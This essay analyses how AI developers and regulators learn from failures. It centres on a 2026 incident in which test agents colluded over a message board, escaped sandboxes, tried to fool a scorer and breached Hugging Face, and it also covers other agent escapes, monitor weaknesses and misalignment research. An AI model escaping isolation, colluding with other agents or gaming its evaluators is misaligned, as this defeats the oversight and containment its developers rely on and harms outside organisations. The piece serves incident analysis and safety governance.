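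Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that some fixes hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the system prompt told it to answer in a code-like template. The effect still appeared in a model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. GPT-4.1 also showed some misalignment after training on harmless-looking teaching examples, when the test questions resembled those examples.

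Early stopping may have the same weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their two early-stopped models did about as badly as the fully trained version.

These experiments used deliberately bad data. Other AI models scored most of the answers, and the scorers in Schreiber and Goldstein's study agreed only moderately. A malicious reply to a test question is not the same as a harmful action. Even so, the results are a good reason to test an updated model well outside the area of the update, and to include inputs that resemble its training data.

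### The case against freezing

A frozen model also becomes less reliable if its surroundings change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and the frozen model was giving too many false warnings. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

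Gradual decline seems to be common. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard model types on 32 datasets and found that performance worsened over time in 91 per cent of the combinations. These models were much simpler than language models, so the figure may not apply to language models. But a frozen language model lacks information about events after its training, and people have time to find inputs that make it misbehave.

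How often to retrain depends on how fast the model's performance declines and how risky the updates are. Suppose failures rise by 100 per million uses each month and retraining removes the increase. Suppose also that a faulty update causes 10,000 extra failures per million uses for one month, until the developer restores the old version.

| Time between updates | Average extra failures per million uses, if 2 per cent of updates are faulty | If 20 per cent are faulty |
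|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 250 | 2,050 |
| 2 months | 200 | 1,100 |
| 6 months | 333 | 633 |
| 12 months | 617 | 767 |
| 3 years | 1,806 | 1,856 |

Retraining about every two months works best when updates are reliable, and about every six months when they are unreliable. Never retraining is a poor choice in both cases, and monthly retraining is also poor when a fifth of the updates are faulty. Better tests before release therefore let a developer update more often. But the calculation assumes that people can recover from every failure.

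### How regulators treat changes

Some regulators now let developers agree on future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. It published final guidance in December 2024 and a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers can update a device without a new application for each change the plan covers. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

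*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the intended changes, the manufacturer's methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance allows for automatic updates, updates that people install, and copies of the software that adapt to local conditions. The FDA therefore does not rule out learning during use, but it wants to know the limits beforehand.

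The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Providers must also guard against feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

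These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law.

European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. Beginning with this simpler case is understandable after the X-15. The paper doesn't ban models that go on learning in operation, but a company that wanted to fly one would have no agreed method of showing that it was safe.

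The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper in 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it covers how to manage an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as seeing a benefit in AI that could be "dynamically retrained" on new experience. But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance, so it gives plant owners no permission to use such a system. In the United States, an owner would still have to follow the ordinary rules for changing a plant.

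### A plan worked through

Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. The approved version misses 6 per cent of bleeds. The company wants to retrain the software as hospitals buy new scanners, and proposes a plan for doing so.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may change | The model's parameters, through retraining on scans from new scanners |
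| What may not change | The software is only for adults and only reorders the queue, and radiologists still read every scan |
| Test before release | On 500 new scans with bleeds, the model misses no more than 30 in total and none of the 150 large ones |
| Test for forgetting | It misses no more bleeds than the current version on scans from any older scanner |
| Release | It runs unseen beside the current version for a month, then goes to five hospitals, then to the rest |
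| Rollback | The company restores the old version if the new one misses 20 or more of the 200 or so bleeds that radiologists confirm each month, or any large bleed |

The limits are less strict than they look. By the rule of three, finding all 150 large bleeds shows only that the model misses fewer than about 1 in 50 large bleeds. A model that really misses 8 per cent of all bleeds has about a 1 in 18 chance of passing the 30-miss limit by luck. If the company tried 20 such models with independent results, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one passed. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans for each one.

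The rollback threshold is also a compromise. If the miss rate stays at 6 per cent, the software will still miss 20 or more bleeds in about 2 per cent of months, and the company will then withdraw a good version. If the rate doubles, the rule will trigger a rollback after the first month about five times in six. By the end of that month, about 24 patients will have waited longer than they should have, instead of the usual 12. A radiologist still reads their scans, which gives them some protection. If no radiologist did so, a missed bleed might never be discovered, and nobody would have the figures the rollback rule depends on.

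A plan like this works best for faults that someone can count. It would not have stopped the GPT-4o update unless OpenAI had included a limit on sycophancy in the plan. Some plans might therefore also let an experienced tester stop a release without proving that anything is wrong.

### A language model at the reactor controls

Nuclear engineers have studied neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s, mostly in simulation. In a recent paper, *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to choose how to move a reactor's control rods. Given the current power and a target, the model outputs six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of rods.

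The AI system learned only from examples generated by a simulator, so it did not need to experiment on a real reactor. Lee and colleagues then froze it and tested it in 2,000 simulated power changes.

| Training examples | Final power within 1 per cent of target | Within 5 per cent | Within 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 per cent of runs | 36.9 per cent | 61.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 26.2 per cent | 83.9 per cent | 96.0 per cent |
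| 100,000 | 92.0 per cent | 97.4 per cent | 100 per cent |

More data clearly helped. Almost all of the largest model's remaining failures came from 75 runs in which it moved both groups of rods at once, and only 23 of those runs ended within 5 per cent of the target. A simple check outside the model could flag such commands for review. The paper gives the worst error as under 2 per cent, which cannot be right if 2.6 per cent of runs missed the target by more than 5 per cent.

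The comparison with conventional control is weak. A simple proportional rule succeeded in 40.7 per cent of runs at the 5 per cent limit, and a version with six different gains succeeded in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there are better conventional methods they did not test. Neither the model nor the proportional rules could use feedback, as a real controller would, because the simulator accepted one command and returned only the final power.

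The main tests also always started with the rods in the same position. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model on two starting positions, with 50,000 examples of each. It ended within 5 per cent of the target in 99.6 per cent of runs from the original position and 90.3 per cent from the other, where its worst error was 21.2 per cent. The share of runs from the original position that ended within 1 per cent fell from 92.0 per cent to 67.3 per cent. This resembles the stability-plasticity dilemma, since covering more situations made the model less precise in a familiar one. But the model had only half as many examples of the familiar situation, which may explain part of the loss.

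All of this evidence comes from simulations. Completing 2,000 runs without an error above 10 per cent rules out only error rates above about 1 in 667 runs. A plant that changed power once a day could have such an error every 22 months and still be consistent with the result. The simulations also left out faulty sensors, worn equipment and operator intervention, all of which occur in real plants. Lee and colleagues say that their results do not show that the model is safe to use, and they describe it as a possible component in a system with other protections.

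The model could next suggest rod movements at a working plant while the usual controller and operators make the real ones. This would be safe and would show how the model handles real sensor readings. However, when a suggestion differed from the actual movement, the test would not show how the reactor would have responded to the suggestion. Engineers would have to estimate that with a simulator, or try the suggestion on a research reactor where a wrong movement could do little harm.

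## AI developers: learning from incidents or stopping first

A frozen model cannot correct itself after a failure, but its developer can retrain it, restrict its use or build the next one differently. The developer is then the part of the system that learns, along with any regulator that collects reports from several developers. AI companies and their critics disagree about whether this kind of learning can keep working as models become more capable.

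### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a model, watch how people use it and apply the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can. It therefore treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, and at first withheld GPT‑2. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, which would let developers practise on each one before they build the next.

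The argument needs four premises:

1. Real use reveals faults that tests miss.
2. The failures of present models are bearable.
3. Lessons from one model apply to the next.
4. The developer notices failures and corrects their causes before it builds something more dangerous.

There is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. The sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good in testing, and OpenAI saw the problem within days of releasing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, writes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can bring out a model's abilities and risks as fully as the internet will, and that developers should set their safety thresholds accordingly.

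OpenAI is more cautious about the next two premises. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also acknowledges that some future risks may be unacceptable, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users, or release the model's outputs but not the model itself. The fourth premise is mostly implicit.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives a further reason for gradual release: society needs time to adjust. That reason would hold even if the developer learned nothing.

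Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company might use the argument. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), he thought the argument made OpenAI more likely to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection does not contradict any of the four premises, since a developer could accept them all and still require evidence of safety before each release.

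OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that went roughly as the policy intends. A few staff were using a new model built to work for long periods without supervision. They told it to post one set of results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it got around a restriction on outside access and also posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned this and other failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable by itself.

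OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the faults it had seen, but weaker evidence about new ones, since the replays came from the same episodes that had shaped the safeguards. OpenAI could not undo the leak. It quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work, which in this case did no harm.

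### The case for getting it right the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers will not be able to learn from the failure that matters most. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument can be set out as follows:

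1. Developers may build an AI system that could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
2. If such a system has goals that conflict with human survival, its first serious failure will be final.
3. Experience with weaker systems cannot show how it will behave, because a weak system has no opportunity to take control. One that would do so if it could might behave well until then.
4. Nobody has a theory of these systems good enough to make up for the missing experience.

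Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt with methods that are not ready, so governments should stop them from trying. They compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot reach it after launch to repair a fault that appears only in space.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that there may be a first critical attempt but disputed the third premise. He thought researchers could learn a great deal beforehand by producing similar failures in weaker systems and seeing which remedies work. He also expected AI to speed up research greatly before any system could overpower humanity, which would help supply the knowledge that is missing according to the fourth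 premise.

Christiano is right that developers can learn before a final failure, as engineers learn a lot about a space probe by testing it in a vacuum chamber. But a vacuum chamber reproduces the conditions of space, whereas nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take control. Researchers can only make a system believe it has that chance, and a capable system may recognise the test.

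OpenAI's expectation of gradual progress is also an objection to the third premise, but a less successful one, because a gradual change in a system can abruptly change its behaviour. For example, the adaptive controller whose gain drifted kept improving until just before it became unstable.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the first premise. They see talk of disaster caused by hypothetical future AI as a distraction from how risks arise in real systems, through the interaction of software, staff and incentives. Their argument is a reason to study present systems, but it does not show that the premise is false.

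MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* disputes the premise that failures are bearable. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent this. A lesson is of no use to people who do not survive it. Such a failure would not be worth risking even if developers learned less by waiting, as OpenAI could argue.

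Both sides could accept that a flattering chatbot is a tolerable failure and human extinction is not. They disagree about whether developers will recognise the point between the two where they should stop learning by trial and error. That depends on how quickly developers notice what their models are doing, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence of how quickly they do.

### The Hugging Face breach

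In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, during an internal test of the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was a copy of a model that worked through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments called sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

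OpenAI's technical report describes warnings going back two months:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the messages and began to add their own.
- By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
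- On 5 July, after the service had broken down, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Another internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and the next day, 69 days after the first message, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

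Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's staff did act on the most obvious one, but treated it as a security fault in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The American air defence command likewise fixed only one cause after its false alarm in 1979.

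The signs were also less clear at the time. One of the outside investigators admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to assuming that reports of agents leaving notes were a garbled account of something ordinary.

Those investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In the week the investigators studied, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the findings that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They mistakenly thought the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.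 The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference affects the remedy, because if most agents wanted to deceive the scorer, hiding the solutions better would not remove their reason for the attack.

Both accounts point to tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Training had made matters worse. In an earlier exercise, for example, an agent was rewarded for finding a way to copy a hidden answer, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this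 kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model.

The outside review did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or repairs were adequate, because its agreement with the company excluded these questions. METR took no payment, and Greenblatt praises OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 records of agents' work. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted outside reviewers to have the access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have. The objection is fair, because outsiders need to examine the repairs to judge whether the company has learned.

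### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its AI monitors, which read an agent's reasoning and actions, to training and testing. Earlier monitoring had concentrated on staff using models to write code. This explains how OpenAI could say on 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own agents, that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to the long-running model. The statement, in its published account of that model, covered internal use under the new monitoring, while the attack came from tests.

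The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had needed a reason to stop. The new rule is close to the practice on aircraft carriers, where any sailor may halt operations.

The rule will be hard to keep if there are many false alarms. Suppose the monitors check a million runs a day. If they wrongly raise a severe alert in 1 run in a million, staff will get one false alert a day and can investigate it properly. At 1 in 10,000, they would get 100 a day and soon learn to dismiss them. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had by then improved its detection of exactly this behaviour.

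### Other incidents and pauses

Similar events happened elsewhere. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

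In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere.

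| Incident | When it happened | When detected | When disclosed | What changed | Did something similar recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | It disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September |
| OpenAI's agents on US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI warned the agencies | Another OpenAI model reached the internet on or about 20 September |
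| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July, with warnings from May | 19–20 July | 21 July | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, new rules for halting tests | Yes, in September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | On or about 20 September | By 20 September | By 25 September | No internet access during training, more testing of defences | Agents told to try escaped again, and OpenAI then made repairs |

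The September incident is the clearest evidence that OpenAI had become faster at catching this kind of failure but could not yet prevent it. Two months after the company began strengthening its isolation measures, a configuration error gave a research model some access to the internet. OpenAI responded almost at once and contained the incident, whereas in the summer it had taken over two months to understand what was happening.

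Pauses also became more common. OpenAI stopped all work with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. The September incident led to a wider halt. Condon quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its own systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the faults they found. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. This claim does not rule out routes that take more effort.

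Deliberate escapes are a much better source of lessons than accidental ones. They are a little like the worst-case experiments in recombinant DNA research, because people expect the failure and can confine the damage. But 11 days, though enough to close known gaps, is probably too short to find out why training produces models that look for gaps.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Also in late October, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

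In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, before any public harm, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer committed only to learning from use might have released it to a few customers first. OpenAI treated the test results as reason enough to stop, as critics such as Brundage had wanted.

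### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before continuing a frontier training run, meaning one that produces a model at the limit of current ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for developing AI as well as deploying it.

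The proposal moves the decision earlier. A safety case required only before release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

A safety case for training might claim that agents cannot affect anything outside the company. The supporting argument could be that the agents have no open route to the internet and that monitors would detect an attempt to find one. The evidence could include the results of deliberate escape attempts. A reviewer can then challenge each part separately.

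A safety case can become outdated as the model changes. OpenAI could have written a reasonable case based on isolation in early May, but it would have been false by 26 May. A useful case therefore has to list its assumptions, describe how staff will check each one, and require a halt when one fails. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would have stopped the tests two weeks before the break-in.

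Evidence from one setting may also mislead in another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem on the 737 MAX partly by pointing to its good record in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots, and two airliners crashed. An AI developer that cites the good behaviour of its previous model makes the same kind of argument, but knows less than Boeing did about how the old and new versions differ.

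It also matters who judges the case, because a developer that approves its own will review it under the same pressures that encourage it to continue training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose which week outside investigators could study. An independent reviewer of a training run would need to be able to request earlier records.

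### Who has to report an incident

Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes reporting duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice adds detailed reporting deadlines.

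| Place | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
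| New York | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

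The Hugging Face breach fits these rules poorly. Nobody was hurt, so in California the duty would probably depend on the clause about deception. The agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The clause excludes deception in tests designed to produce it, and lawyers could argue whether a hacking test counts. The European code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better.

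Shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference in this case. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI learned of this one on about 20 July. It told the public on 21 July, before New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. The delay that mattered was the time OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing.

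The laws also leave out most of the useful warnings. Probably none of them would have required a report of the messages in May or the takeover of the internal service in July. The American nuclear precursor programme, by contrast, relies mostly on reports of faults that did no harm. An AI regulator that receives only reports of deaths and near-catastrophes will have very few cases to learn from, and most will arrive late.

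Internal use is another weak point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk procedures to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases. California requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could help, but they cover what a company expects to go wrong, so they would not have mentioned the message board.

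The public also has limited access to the incident reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage frankness, as it did in the nuclear industry's peer reviews, but other developers need enough detail to check whether they have the same fault. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst. It would be sensible to apply this to small incidents too, at least within the industry.

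### How far the older lessons apply

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that people and AI systems working together on dangerous tasks should form a high-reliability organisation. He drew on the five hallmarks of such organisations and suggested, for example, that AI systems should monitor their own behaviour for anomalies and near misses, and should combine diverse models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome.

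OpenAI's AI monitors partly apply this idea, and they may have the same weakness as separately written versions of a program. If a monitor and the agent it watches come from the same company and were trained on similar data, both may fail to detect the same problem.

Dietterich also thought AI should monitor the people for complacency or overconfidence and have the power to stop operations. This would be risky if the monitoring model had learned to please its users or to manipulate its own assessment. But a halt can usually be reversed, so it is one of the safer powers to give a machine, except where stopping is dangerous.

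Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind many famous disasters, but that organisations failed to act because of incentives, poor communication and constant rushing. They see the same conditions in the technology industry. The Hugging Face breach fits their account well, since different people at OpenAI each had part of the warning. However, their examples are all disasters, so they cannot show how many organisations had the same habits and came to no harm.

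Nuclear experience is harder to apply. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works and lists common objections to the comparison: AI has many uses, is difficult to detect, comes largely from private companies, and develops quickly in directions that experts dispute. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, for example by showing that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Much of this literature concerns weapons and treaties, which have little to do with how plant operators learn from equipment failures such as a stuck valve.

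For learning from incidents, the biggest difference between reactors and AI models is how long a design lasts. A reactor may run for decades under one licence, so its operators build up a record. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's record is only partly relevant to the new one. Developers can partly compensate by running a model many times. By the rule of three, three million runs without a failure would support an upper bound of one failure in a million, and a large company can collect that many quickly. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the breach.

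But the rule assumes the runs are independent, and the 1,200 agents were not. Suppose that one agent in 100,000 would start a message board if none existed, and that 700 out of every 1,200 agents would join an attack once they found one. Testing agents separately would show a rate of 1 in 100,000. In groups of 1,200, about one group in 84 would contain an agent that starts a board, and that group would produce an attack with hundreds of participants. Averaged over all the groups, about 1 agent in 143 would take part, 700 times the rate in the separate tests.

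Nuclear engineers also understand the accidents they are trying to prevent well enough to calculate how fast an uncooled core heats up and which pumps would stop it. AI researchers have no comparable model of why an agent abandons its task and attacks another company, so a precursor score for the events of May would have been mostly guesswork. A regulator could still rank such events by simple facts like how many safeguards failed and whether anyone noticed.

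Competition makes it harder for AI developers to share what they learn from incidents. American utilities accepted peer review more easily because most of them sold electricity in separate regions. AI companies, like utilities, may suffer for each other's accidents, but they compete for the same customers, and a full account of a failure can reveal how they train their models. Hatz cites research on nuclear cooperation between rival states, which found that, for this reason, sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust. Each developer also knows that its rivals may continue while it pauses. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

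Safety work can speed up the same race. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety raises the risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Rasmussen saw the same tendency in drivers, who took more risks when they had better brakes. Regulators can counter it by setting in advance how much of a new safety margin a developer may use up, but nobody yet knows how to measure that margin for AI.

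Dietterich advised against using AI wherever the organisation around it cannot be reliable, and this advice holds even when designs don't last and theory is poor. His example was face recognition, which gave police in South Wales 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches at 15 public events. Officers could cope with that if they had time to check each alarm, but not if they were facing a person believed to be armed. The same advice applies to a developer that switches off safeguards for an experiment. Between May and July, OpenAI could not tell what its agents were doing quickly enough to run such experiments safely, and nobody outside the company has yet confirmed that it now can.
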